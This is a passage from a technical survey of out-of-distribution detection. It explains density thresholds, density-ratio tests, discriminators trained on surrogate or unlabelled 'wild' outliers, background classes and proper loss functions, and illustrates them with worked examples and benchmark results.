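The game becomes interesting when Q has to differ from P by some minimum amount Λ:

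D(Q‖P) = Σₓ Q(x) log₂( Q(x) / P(x) ) ≥ Λ.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits. The order of its arguments matters because D(P‖Q) is infinite whenever Q leaves out a single input that inliers produce, so an adversary could satisfy a constraint on D(P‖Q) while sending only the most typical inliers. With the constraint as written, El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that the adversary never needs more than two distinct inputs, unless the detector can do no better than the coin flip. The best r is then the solution of a linear program.

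In the four-input example with Λ = 2 bits and δ = 0.20, the detector's best choice without randomising is to flag C and D. The adversary replies with about 49% D and 51% B, so the guaranteed detection rate is 49%. The randomised detector found by the linear program flags every D, 66% of the Cs, 17% of the Bs and none of the As, which guarantees 58%, far more than the coin flip's 20%. No threshold on a single score could achieve this.

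However, the guarantee depends heavily on the constraint. The original outliers are 2.16 bits from the inliers, so the guarantee covers them. The new outliers, on which the original ranking failed, are only 0.04 bits away, so the constraint excludes them. Choosing Λ means deciding how closely outliers may resemble inliers, which is itself a loose outlier model.

Flagging the rarest inputs is the best non-random policy in the worst case if the adversary is free enough to attack rare inputs, but it is not always best. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give a counterexample with three inputs, whose inlier shares are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85. With a false-alarm limit of 0.10, a detector can flag only one of the first two. If the outlier shares are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, flagging the more common of the two catches twice as many outliers.

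### The critique by Li and colleagues

Most detectors in use compute a score from a classifier trained on inliers, without making any of these assumptions explicitly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this whole approach is misconceived. Feature-based methods test whether an input's internal features lie far from those seen in training. Uncertainty-based methods, which include the MSP, test whether the classifier is unsure which inlier label to assign. Neither is the same as testing whether the input came from a different distribution.

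Training doesn't push a network to learn features that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance (the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the features vary), a common feature-based score, had an AUROC of 0.537.

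Sometimes the features do contain the information needed to detect outliers, but which features matter depends on the outliers. For four ImageNet classifiers, the team used the outliers themselves to pick the most useful feature directions for the Mahalanobis distance, which raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one classifier, as in the reversed four-input example, the directions that helped against one outlier set made detection worse on others, in this case a set of textures and a set of plants and animals.

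The uncertainty-based scores performed poorly on inliers like B, such as ImageNet photographs whose labels are ambiguous because they show objects from several classes. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, was only about 0.6. Across 14 classifiers, the scores accepted over 60% of outliers on average at the threshold that accepts 95% of inliers.

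The failure also appeared in text. A language model trained on Multi-NLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted more than 95% of SNLI and more than 92% of QNLI, two other datasets. The SNLI figure is weaker evidence of failure because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so a detector meant only to flag unseen classes should accept it.

Li and colleagues also find problems with training on outliers. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, outlier exposure improved detection of most unseen classes but not of handwritten digits, and it cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes in altered images. They object that the classifier still has only inlier classes to choose from, but K class probabilities can signal an outlier by becoming more even. They also tried adding an outlier class, with keyboards and porcupines as inliers and cups and skyscrapers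 as training outliers. This detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Li and colleagues' experiments make a good case that the usual scores measure the wrong thing, but fixing this is harder. They want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, which requires a ratio containing p(x|out). A method that sees only inliers would still have to assume something about the outlier distribution. Li and colleagues nearly concede this when they call an extra class the most natural fix, provided its examples represent future outliers.

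Their estimates of "irreducible" error also need care. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both inliers and outliers, and counted its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as error that no feature-based method could remove. Even for the largest network they tested, the shortfall on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. But a nonlinear score might do better, so this is a limit on linear scores only. The results of Lee and Kang suggest that the estimates may also be too low, because a classifier fitted to one outlier dataset partly learns to recognise that dataset, and so its success overstates what a detector could achieve on outliers from a new source.

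Some apparent failures are mistakes in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below chance. The test treated memos as outliers, but the network's training data and the detector's inlier data both included memos, so ranking them as inliers was correct. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained, the AUROC on memos was 0.911.

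This kind of leakage probably doesn't account for the results of Li and colleagues. Balachandran proposes a test for it, which looks for a class that a supervised classifier separates almost perfectly while every detector fitted only to inliers does poorly. The test flagged only one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran considers hard rather than leaked. In 19 clean settings, a linear classifier given outlier labels reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels did as well. Unlike in the experiment with cats and dogs, the measurements contained the information needed to find the outliers, but without labels there was no way to tell which part of it to use.

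## Thresholding a density assumes a particular outlier distribution

Many detectors avoid naming an outlier distribution. They fit a model to p(x|in) and flag inputs whose estimated density is low. This rule contains an outlier model all the same. Scale the pixel values so that every image is a point in the unit cube [0,1]^D, where D is the number of pixel values. The uniform distribution on the cube has density 1 everywhere, so for uniform outliers

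L(x) = p(x|in) / 1 = p(x|in).

Flagging inputs with low density is therefore the Neyman–Pearson test against uniform outliers. Zhang and Wischik credit Bishop with proposing a constant p(x|out) in 1994 to express that outliers could appear anywhere. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, used the link in the other direction. They trained a classifier to separate the data from samples of a chosen reference distribution, in order to find where the data's density relative to that reference exceeds some level. Bitterwolf and colleagues state as a lemma that p(x|in) ranks inputs exactly as p(x|in) / (p(x|in) + λ) does, and the second expression is the inlier posterior when the outliers are uniform noise.

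In the four-input example, a uniform outlier distribution gives each input a share of 0.25, so the ratios for A to D are 2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. These ratios produce the original ranking, which did well against the original outliers and worse than chance against the new ones.

A density threshold can also be optimal when outliers are not uniform. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the density can be optimal only if L depends on x through p(x|in) alone. L must also increase with p(x|in). Inliers from N(0,1) and outliers from N(0, 2²) meet both conditions, because the outlier density is proportional to the fourth root of the inlier density. Thresholding a density therefore assumes some outlier distribution of this kind. For photographs, the uniform distribution is a strange choice because its samples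 look like television static.

### Uniform in which coordinates?

Whether a distribution is uniform depends on how one records the input. Take the earlier example of a brightness x between 0 and 1 with inlier density 2x. Recording x² instead of x made the density flat, and recording x³ reverses the order:

| Recorded quantity | Density at x = 0.2 | Density at x = 0.8 | Outlier density assumed, on the original scale |
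|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1 |
| x² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2x |
| x³ | 3.33 | 0.83 | 3x² |

The last column shows the distribution that is uniform in the recorded quantity, expressed on the original scale. Someone who records x³ and thresholds the density assumes that outliers tend to be brighter than inliers, and so flags bright inputs first.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that one can produce almost any ranking in this way. Pick a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. With a single coordinate, record

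z = f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t|in) / s(t) dt.

The derivative of f is p(x|in)/s(x), and changing variables divides the inlier density by this derivative, so the density at z = f(x) is s(x). With more coordinates, it is enough to transform one of them this way. The score s is therefore the inlier density in some coordinates, whether it is excellent or useless as a score.

Fixing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't remove this freedom. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a continuous invertible map that leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged but swaps the densities of an inlier and an outlier. The map first spreads the data out uniformly. It then rotates a small region around the midpoint of the two points, by half a turn at the points and by less and less towards the edge, and then undoes the spreading.

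Their conclusion rests on the principle that, with unlimited data, an invertible change of encoding should not change which objects count as anomalies. A density ratio satisfies this principle because the Jacobians cancel, but a density does not. The argument is less direct when there are finitely many possible inputs, as with 8-bit images, because relabelling them does not change their probabilities. But someone still had to choose the grid, and Le Lan and Dinh note that the probabilities depend on what counts as the same input.

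### Looking for the right representation

Järve and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson. If density is optimal when outliers are uniform, one can try to work in a representation where they are uniform. They conjecture that such a representation always exists. For well-behaved densities it does, because an invertible map can make the outliers uniform if its Jacobian determinant at each x has absolute value p(x|out). In the new coordinates the inlier density is then

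p′(f(x)|in) = p(x|in) / p(x|out) = L(x).

So this representation exists, but constructing it takes the same knowledge of p(x|out) as computing the density ratio directly.

Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to inlier features from the last hidden layer of an existing standard image classifier. They compared it on the OpenOOD benchmark with six strong competing scores computed from the same classifier. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

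| In-distribution | Near outliers: density | Near outliers: best competitor | Far outliers: density | Far outliers: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.29 | 90.64 | 91.74 | 93.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.23 | 81.05 | 79.38 | 82.92 |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.24 | 83.69 | 63.83 | 93.90 |

On CIFAR-10 the density comes close to the best methods, but on ImageNet-200 it is barely better than guessing for near outliers. A poor fit probably explains part of that failure. A Gaussian with independent coordinates, fitted to the same ImageNet-200 features, reached 70.89% and 77.19%, and Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. They did not check whether the outliers were even roughly uniform in these features, so the results are weak evidence for or against the optimality argument itself.

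### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known failure of density thresholds. They trained Glow, an invertible network that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10 and evaluated it on SVHN, a set of house-number images. They measured bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average log-density was about 3,300 bits higher for SVHN images than for CIFAR-10 test images.

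The same thing happened with a model of clothing photographs tested on handwritten digits, and with two other types of generative model. Averaging five models did not change this. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The reverse did not happen when a model was trained on house numbers, as it did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

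Zhang and Wischik reproduce the effect with one number per input and a perfect model. Let the inliers follow N(0,1) and the outliers N(0, ε²) with ε below 1. The inlier log-density is −½ log 2π − x²/2, and its average is

- −½ log 2π − ½ over the inliers,
- −½ log 2π − ε²/2 over the outliers.

Zhang and Wischik print the first term with the opposite sign, which does not affect the comparison. The outliers score higher by (1 − ε²)/2, and with D independent coordinates the gap is D times as large. For a single coordinate, the density's AUROC is (2/π) arctan ε, or about 6% when ε = 0.1. The density ratio instead flags the centre, as shown earlier.

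Nalisnick and colleagues found roughly this arrangement in the real data. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's house numbers vary less. Summed over all positions, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The team approximated the log-density by a quadratic around the common mean. For a version of Glow that stretches volume equally everywhere, the quadratic curves downwards whatever the network's parameters are, so the less variable dataset gets the higher average log-density. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They call the approximation crude, but it implies that fading images towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, should raise their density. When they tested this, the density rose for both datasets.

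### Low density is not the same as few samples

Density is probability per unit of volume, so the number of samples in a region depends on both its density and its volume. A dense region can therefore be empty if it is small enough. The result surprised people because CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, and it seems that a region without training examples should have a low density.

Zhang and Wischik illustrate this with a standard Gaussian in D dimensions. Its density is highest at the origin, but when D is large, almost all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √D. For D = 3,072, that distance is about 55 standard deviations, and a sample near the origin is practically impossible.

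The most probable outcome can also be very rare in coin flips, where volume plays no part. Zhang and colleagues consider 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, which is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But there are about 2.4 × 10²³ sequences with 75 heads, so one of them occurs in about 9% of trials, while all heads occurs about once in 3 trillion trials.

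Le Lan and Dinh have an example in colour space. Nearly all pixels in an image are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 10. About one in 1,000 is white and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, each spread over a cube with sides of length 1. The black pixels fill 1,000 times the volume of the white ones, so the two have equal densities, and a density threshold flags only the dark grey. A person looking at the image would pick out the white pixels. (Le Lan and Dinh print the white share as 1001⁻³, but the equal densities require 1/1001.)

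Some researchers responded with typicality tests, which flag inputs whose log-density is unusually high or unusually low. Such a test would flag a sequence of 100 heads. Zhang and colleagues object that the set of typical sequences is an arbitrary choice of what to accept. Replacing one 75-heads sequence in the set with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. The new set is therefore better if the aim is a small set that contains nearly all inliers. Typicality tests also depend on the coordinates, since they use the same density.

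### Corrections as choices of outlier distribution

Other researchers kept the density and corrected it. Zhang and Wischik observe that several of these corrections divide p(x|in) by a second distribution, so each amounts to a choice of p(x|out).

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from DNA. They wanted to flag short sequences from bacteria discovered after their training data was collected, but their model's density depended heavily on the share of the bases G and C, which says little about whether a species is new. They imagined each input as a background part and a meaningful part, generated independently:

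p(x) = p · p(meaningful part).

To isolate the second factor, Ren and colleagues trained another model on inliers with some positions replaced at random, usually between 10% and 20%. The replacements destroy the meaningful patterns but keep the overall composition. If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels in the ratio of their densities. Using this ratio as the score implicitly treats corrupted inliers as the outliers. AUROC rose from 62.6% to 75.5% on the bacteria, and from 9.5% to 93.1% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. They tuned the replacement rate on different outliers from those used for testing.

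A second correction uses file size. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports correlations below −0.9 between the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 models and the complexity of the images, as measured by compressors. Simple images get high densities almost regardless of what they show. The proposed score adds the compressed length in bits, ℓ(x), to the log-density:

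log₂ p(x|in) + ℓ(x) = log₂ [ p(x|in) / 2^(−ℓ(x)) ].

This score is a log ratio, up to a constant, if outliers have probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ(x)). Such outliers are mostly images that a general-purpose compressor compresses well.

The assumed outliers can also share the texture of the inliers. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) divides the density from a full model by the density from a model that uses only a small neighbourhood of each pixel, so the assumed outliers have realistic strokes and surfaces but no larger structure. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020) divides by the density from a model trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, so the assumed outliers are web pictures in general. Of the four, this is closest to the photographs that a deployed classifier might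 receive by mistake.

If each correction is tuned to its own outliers, it should do well on some test sets and badly on others. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) includes such a comparison, with clothing photographs as the inliers. The AUROC values, in per cent, include these:

| Outliers | Density alone | Background model | Compressed length |
|---|---|---|---|
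| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16.5 | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 63.0 | 96.7 | 62.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.8 | 54.6 | 99.9 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 100.0 | 99.1 | 50.8 |
| Noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 49.0 |

Both corrections fix the failure on digits, but each then fails on outliers that the plain density detects almost perfectly. The compressed-length score has particular trouble with noise, which barely compresses. This makes 2^(−ℓ(x)) tiny, and dividing by it offsets the low inlier density that would otherwise identify noise as an outlier.

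According to *Resultant* (2024), dividing by a background model's likelihood widens the average gap in log-score between inliers and outliers only if outliers have a higher average log-likelihood than inliers under that model. Unseen outliers may not meet this condition. Hölle and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that stand-in outliers may bias the ratio their road-scene detector estimates, and they train the detector to estimate its uncertainty about that ratio.

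### Is the density wrong, or the model?

Zhang and colleagues deny that images of house numbers have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. They assume that the two datasets have disjoint supports, so they attribute the failures to estimation error.

A model can make this error while fitting the inliers very well. Suppose there are a million equally likely inlier images and 10,000 outlier images, and a model moves 1% of the probability from the inliers to the outliers, spreading it evenly. Each outlier now has probability 10⁻⁶ and each inlier 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every outlier scores higher than every inlier and the AUROC is zero. But the average log-likelihood of the inliers has dropped by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83, and 99% of the images the model generates are inliers. With 100 outlier images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the log-likelihood falls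 by only about 0.0001.

Independent work supports the idea that these models learn the wrong things. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that networks like Glow learn local pixel correlations that are not specific to the training images. However, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that a failed density test doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad, because typical inputs may not be the densest ones.

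The dispute is over the assumption that the inlier and outlier distributions have disjoint supports, which Zhang and colleagues themselves call untestable. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise on either dataset makes the supports overlap. Zhang and colleagues think overlap has implausible consequences. To demonstrate one, they treated a trained Glow model as the true in-distribution and fitted a second, worse model to 40,000 of its samples. The worse model separated celebrity faces from the inliers better than the true density did, with an AUROC of 98% against 96%. The density ratio can explain this result. The true density is the best score for uniform outliers, but faces aren't uniformly distributed, so a wrong density can happen to rank them better.

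Estimation error could plausibly explain the result on house numbers, but that doesn't make density thresholds reliable in practice, because generative models are usually checked by their likelihood on held-out inliers, which can hardly detect the error. Nor does this explanation help with near outliers that could pass for inliers, where even the true density would be positive. Both accounts can also explain why a density ratio sometimes works. Its denominator may describe the outliers better than a constant does, or it may contain the same errors as the numerator and cancel them.

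### Densities against discriminators

If a density is equivalent to a discriminator between inliers and uniform noise, one can train both and compare them. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this in an appendix, with CIFAR-10 as the inliers. The table shows AUROC in per cent for the discriminator and two density models: PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and a variational autoencoder (VAE). The means cover seven outlier sets and exclude the noise.

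| Outliers | PixelCNN++ density | VAE density | Discriminator against noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 7.14 | 20.98 | 71.22 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 89.02 | 83.03 | 34.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.96 | 51.32 | 47.32 |
| Mean of seven sets | 57.05 | 57.97 | 45.90 |
| Uniform noise | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

All three methods perfectly detect the outliers they are designed for in theory, but on other outliers they do little better than random guessing on average. They also disagree greatly with one another, although their population optima rank all inputs identically. This is because uniform noise almost never resembles a photograph. The discriminator's loss fell almost to zero within a few passes through the data, and after that nothing in training determined how it should rank one photograph against another. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences between the methods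 to chance.

Bitterwolf and colleagues made the same comparison for the background model of Ren and colleagues, using inliers with 10% of their pixels altered as the outliers. Without the noise, the mean AUROC is 59.7% for the ratio of two PixelCNN++ models and 52.9% for a discriminator; the printed means, which include noise, are 64.77% and 58.81%. On house numbers the ratio reached 12.57%, compared with the published 93.1%, even though they ran the original code with the original settings. Ren and colleagues had also found a gap between the two estimators. With clothing as the inliers and digits as the outliers, their ratio reached 99.4%, while a discriminator trained against altered inliers reached 45.5%. They suggested that features that reveal altered pixels may not reveal other outliers, a weakness that matters less if the discriminator trains on real photographs.

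## What discriminators and background classes estimate

The most direct way to use surrogate outliers is to train a binary discriminator, a network that outputs a probability q(x) that x is an inlier. With cross-entropy, the loss is −log q(x) for an inlier and −log(1 − q(x)) for an outlier, so the training objective is

E over inliers [−log q(x)] + λ · E over surrogate outliers [−log(1 − q(x))].

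To find the population optimum, we choose the best q at each x separately. A given x contributes

−p(x|in) log q − λ p(x|out) log(1 − q),

where p(x|out) is the distribution of the surrogate outliers. This is convex in q, so the minimum is where the derivative is zero:

p(x|in) / q = λ p(x|out) / (1 − q).

Solving for q gives

q = p(x|in) / (p(x|in) + λ p(x|out)) = L(x) / (L(x) + λ) = p(in|x).

So the discriminator estimates the inlier posterior, as Bitterwolf and colleagues also derive. In practice the network outputs a real number v, its logit, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability, q = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). At the optimum,

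v = log( q / (1 − q) ) = log L(x) − log λ.

Changing λ shifts every logit by the same amount. In the four-input example with the original outliers, the logits of A to D are 2.30, 1.79, −0.69 and −2.48 at λ = 1. Lowering λ to 0.25 adds 1.39 to each and does not change their ranking.

The value of λ depends on how the training code averages the losses. Bitterwolf and colleagues used batches of 128 inliers and 256 outliers but averaged the loss over each group separately, so λ was 1. If they had averaged over all 384 images together, λ would have been 2.

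### Other losses for the same task

Other losses share this optimum with cross-entropy. A loss for probabilities is strictly proper if, whenever the true probability is η, the expected loss is lowest only at the prediction q = η. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) studies how to apply such losses to models that output arbitrary real numbers. It uses a link, an invertible function ψ from probabilities to outputs, and applies the proper loss to the probability ψ⁻¹(v), where v is the model's output. The optimal output is then ψ(p(in|x)). If ψ is strictly increasing, this output ranks inputs as p(in|x) does, and therefore as L does.

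According to *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012), the logistic, exponential, squared and squared hinge losses all have this form. The table gives the optimal outputs for some common losses at λ = 1. The margin m is v for an inlier and −v for an outlier.

| Loss | Optimal v | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−m)) | log(L/λ) | 2.30 | 1.79 | −0.69 | −2.48 |
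| Exponential, e^(−m) | ½ log(L/λ) | 1.15 | 0.90 | −0.35 | −1.24 |
| Squared, (1 − m)² | (L − λ)/(L + λ) | 0.82 | 0.71 | −0.33 | −0.85 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | sign of L − λ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The logistic loss is the binary cross-entropy written in terms of the logit. The first three losses give different numbers but the same ranking. The hinge loss is not strictly proper. Its optimal output depends only on whether an inlier or an outlier is more likely, so A ties with B and C ties with D, which lowers the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.85.

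For a smooth, convex, decreasing margin loss φ, Halkiewicz (2025), in *Compatibility and Exclusivity of Loss Functions under Statistical Optimality*, gives the condition that determines the optimal output:

φ′(−v) / φ′(v) = p(in|x) / (1 − p(in|x)) = L(x) / λ.

For the losses Halkiewicz considers, the left side is a strictly increasing function of v. If the inlier posterior takes values throughout the range from 0 to 1, two such losses have the same optimal outputs only if this function is the same for both. Swapping one of these losses for another therefore requires a new threshold but doesn't change the optimal ranking.

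The link also gives the density ratio, since L = λq/(1 − q). *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits Menon and Ong (2016) with establishing that suitable proper losses give consistent estimates of density ratios, meaning that the estimates approach the truth as the data grow. A strictly proper loss alone is not enough for consistency, which *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) proves only under additional assumptions.

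In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove a bound on the error in q for cross-entropy. When inliers and outliers are equally common, the average error is at most √(excess loss / 2), where the excess loss is the expected loss minus its minimum. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore limits the average error to at most 0.071.

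A small error in the probability can still produce a large error in the ratio. At λ = 1, q = 0.99 corresponds to L = 99 and q = 0.999 to L = 999. The average also covers only inputs drawn from the inlier or surrogate outlier distributions, so the bound does not limit the error on unfamiliar kinds of outliers.

### An extra class for outliers

A discriminator does not say which class an inlier belongs to. One could train a separate classifier for that, or give a single classifier an additional output. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, chose the second option. They label every surrogate outlier K + 1 and train with ordinary cross-entropy. With an outlier weight included, the objective is

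E over inliers [−log q_y(x)] + λ · E over surrogate outliers [−log q_(K+1)(x)],

where q₁ to q_(K+1) are the softmax probabilities. At a given x, label k has weight p(x|in) p(k|x,in) if k is one of the K inlier classes, and the background class has weight λ p(x|out). Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities are proportional to these weights. Dividing each weight by their sum, p(x|in) + λ p(x|out), gives

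- q_k = p(in|x) · p(k|x,in) for k = 1, …, K,
- q_(K+1) = 1 − p(in|x).

At λ = 1, B has an inlier posterior of 0.857, and its most likely class has a posterior of 0.40 among the inlier classes. The optimal classifier assigns a probability of 0.343 to that class, a total of 0.514 to the other three inlier classes, and 0.143 to the background class.

The background-class loss is really a discriminator loss and a classifier loss added together. For an inlier with label y,

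−log q_y = −log(1 − q_(K+1)) − log( q_y / (1 − q_(K+1)) ).

The first term is the discriminator's loss on an inlier, with 1 − q_(K+1) as the predicted probability. The second is the cross-entropy of an ordinary K-class classifier, whose probabilities are the first K outputs rescaled to sum to 1. For an outlier, the loss is −log q_(K+1), which is also the discriminator's loss.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a model that keeps the two parts separate. Its network also has K + 1 outputs, but the softmax covers only the first K, and the last output is the discriminator's logit. The two models have the same information at their population optima. They differ in how the network computes the discriminator's logit. With a background class it is

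log Σₖ exp f_k(x) − f_(K+1)(x), with the sum over the K inlier classes,

so the logits that choose among the inlier classes also help to decide whether x is an inlier. With separate outputs, the two tasks interact only through the shared layers below. Separate outputs also make it possible to train the discriminator on unlabelled inliers, which a background-class classifier can't use directly because every inlier needs a class label.

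The idea of an extra class predates 2021. Thulasidasan and colleagues cite earlier work that filled the class with artificial images, as well as researchers who doubted that it would work. One concern was that the class might capture only outliers whose features align with its weight vector, while real outliers could lie anywhere. Whether this happens depends on what the network can represent and how it extrapolates, which the population optimum doesn't determine. The experiments by Thulasidasan and colleagues were mostly encouraging. Compared with published results for uniform labels, AUROC rose from 83.4% to 97.7% for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on scenes, but fell from 88.3% to 70.7% for a sentiment classifier tested on image captions.

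### Two scores from one model

The background-class model offers two natural scores. One is the total probability of the inlier classes,

s1(x) = 1 − q_(K+1)(x) = p(in|x).

The other is the largest probability of any single inlier class,

s2(x) = max over k ≤ K of q_k(x) = p(in|x) · max p(y|x,in).

Thulasidasan and colleagues flag inputs for which the classifier assigns a high probability to the background class, so they use s1. Someone accustomed to the MSP might choose s2. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the two scores are not equivalent. Only s1 is always equivalent to the density ratio and therefore guaranteed to be optimal for detecting outliers from the training distribution.

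The difference matters most for inputs like B, which has the higher density ratio, and C, which has the clearer class.

| Input | s1, λ = 1 | s1, λ = 0.5 | Largest class posterior | s2, λ = 1 | s2, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.95 | 0.864 | 0.905 |
| B | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.40 | 0.343 | 0.369 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| D | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.40 | 0.031 | 0.057 |

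Ranking by s1 gives A, B, C, D for every λ. Ranking by s2 gives the same order at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.5, C moves above B and the AUROC drops from 0.89 to 0.81. Only the weight in the training loss has changed, while the inliers and outliers are the same.

To see where the order changes, write m(x) for the largest class posterior and take the reciprocal of s2:

1 / s2(x) = 1/m(x) + λ / (m(x) L(x)).

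For each input this is a straight line in λ, and a lower line means a higher score. Two different lines cross at most once, so raising λ can reverse the order of two inputs only once. The lines for B and C cross at λ = 6/7. When λ is close to zero, the first term dominates and s2 ranks almost entirely by the class posterior, as the MSP of an ordinary classifier does. When λ is very large, s2 ranks by L(x) · m(x).

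The disagreement between the two scores is limited. The largest of K inlier probabilities is at least their average, so s1/K ≤ s2 ≤ s1. If s1 is more than K times as high for one input as for another, s2 must rank them in the same order. With four classes, the two scores can still rank B and C differently. With 100 classes, the guarantee is very weak.

Thulasidasan and colleagues' objective has no outlier weight to tune, which they present as an advantage, but it still implies a value of λ. As printed, the objective gives the two averages equal weight, so λ = 1. In their image experiments, they added 100,000 surrogate outliers to a CIFAR training set of 50,000 images, so averaging over the pooled images would give λ = 2. The choice of λ doesn't affect the optimal ranking by s1, but it can affect the ranking by s2.

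Fortunately, one can change λ after training. If the model was trained with weight λ and the desired weight is λ′, the corrected scores are

s1′ = s1 / ( s1 + (λ′/λ)(1 − s1) ) and s2′ = s1′ · s2 / s1.

For B, changing λ = 1 to λ′ = 0.5 raises s1 from 0.857 to 0.923 and s2 from 0.343 to 0.369, matching the table. Using s2 therefore requires choosing λ deliberately, but changing λ doesn't require retraining.

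s2 has some advantages. It penalises inputs that the classifier is likely to mislabel, which is useful for some weightings of errors, as a later section explains. Bitterwolf and colleagues also argue that s2 depends less on the choice of surrogate outliers, because part of it comes from the classifier. Uniform labels lead to a third score, s3, which resembles s2 but is not equivalent to it.

### Outlier samples that contain inliers

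The derivations so far assume that every training outlier comes from p(x|out), but such clean samples can be hard to get. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) proposes using "wild" data instead, the unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier receives. These are easy to collect and may resemble future outliers better than a collection assembled in advance, but many of them are inliers.

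Let π be the share of inliers in the wild sample, so that

p(x|mix) = π p(x|in) + (1 − π) p(x|out).

A discriminator trained to separate known inliers from the wild sample treats all wild inputs as outliers, including those that aren't. In place of L(x), it estimates

M(x) = p(x|in) / p(x|mix) = L(x) / (π L(x) + 1 − π).

The derivative of M with respect to L is (1 − π)/(πL + 1 − π)², which is positive whenever π < 1. M therefore strictly increases with L, so the optimal discriminator ranks inputs in the same order as L, even if 90% of the supposed outliers are inliers.

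This result predates the work on deep networks. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) showed how to turn detection with a contaminated unlabelled sample into binary classification, where the usual alternative was a density threshold. An earlier version of the work, *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009), describes the resulting detectors as optimal "regardless of the distribution on novelties". This is consistent with the earlier finding that no score is best for every kind of outlier. The unlabelled sample contains the outliers to be detected, so it serves as the outlier model, and a different sample would lead to a different detector.

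The Neyman–Pearson view gives the same answer. A detector that flags a fraction α of inliers and misses a fraction β of outliers accepts a fraction π(1 − α) + (1 − π)β of the wild sample. If α is fixed, the first term is constant, so minimizing the fraction of wild inputs accepted also minimizes β.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues use this idea in their method, WOODS, which minimises the share of wild inputs the detector accepts, subject to limits on the share of inliers it flags and on the classifier's loss. Counting errors directly would make training intractable, so they replace each count with a sigmoid, a smooth function between 0 and 1. If the sigmoid's value is read as the probability of accepting x, the population problem without the limit on the classifier's loss is the Neyman–Pearson problem with randomisation allowed, and its solution is a threshold on L. Unlike cross-entropy, this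 loss is meant to find the best decision for one chosen α (5% in their experiments), not to estimate the ratio.

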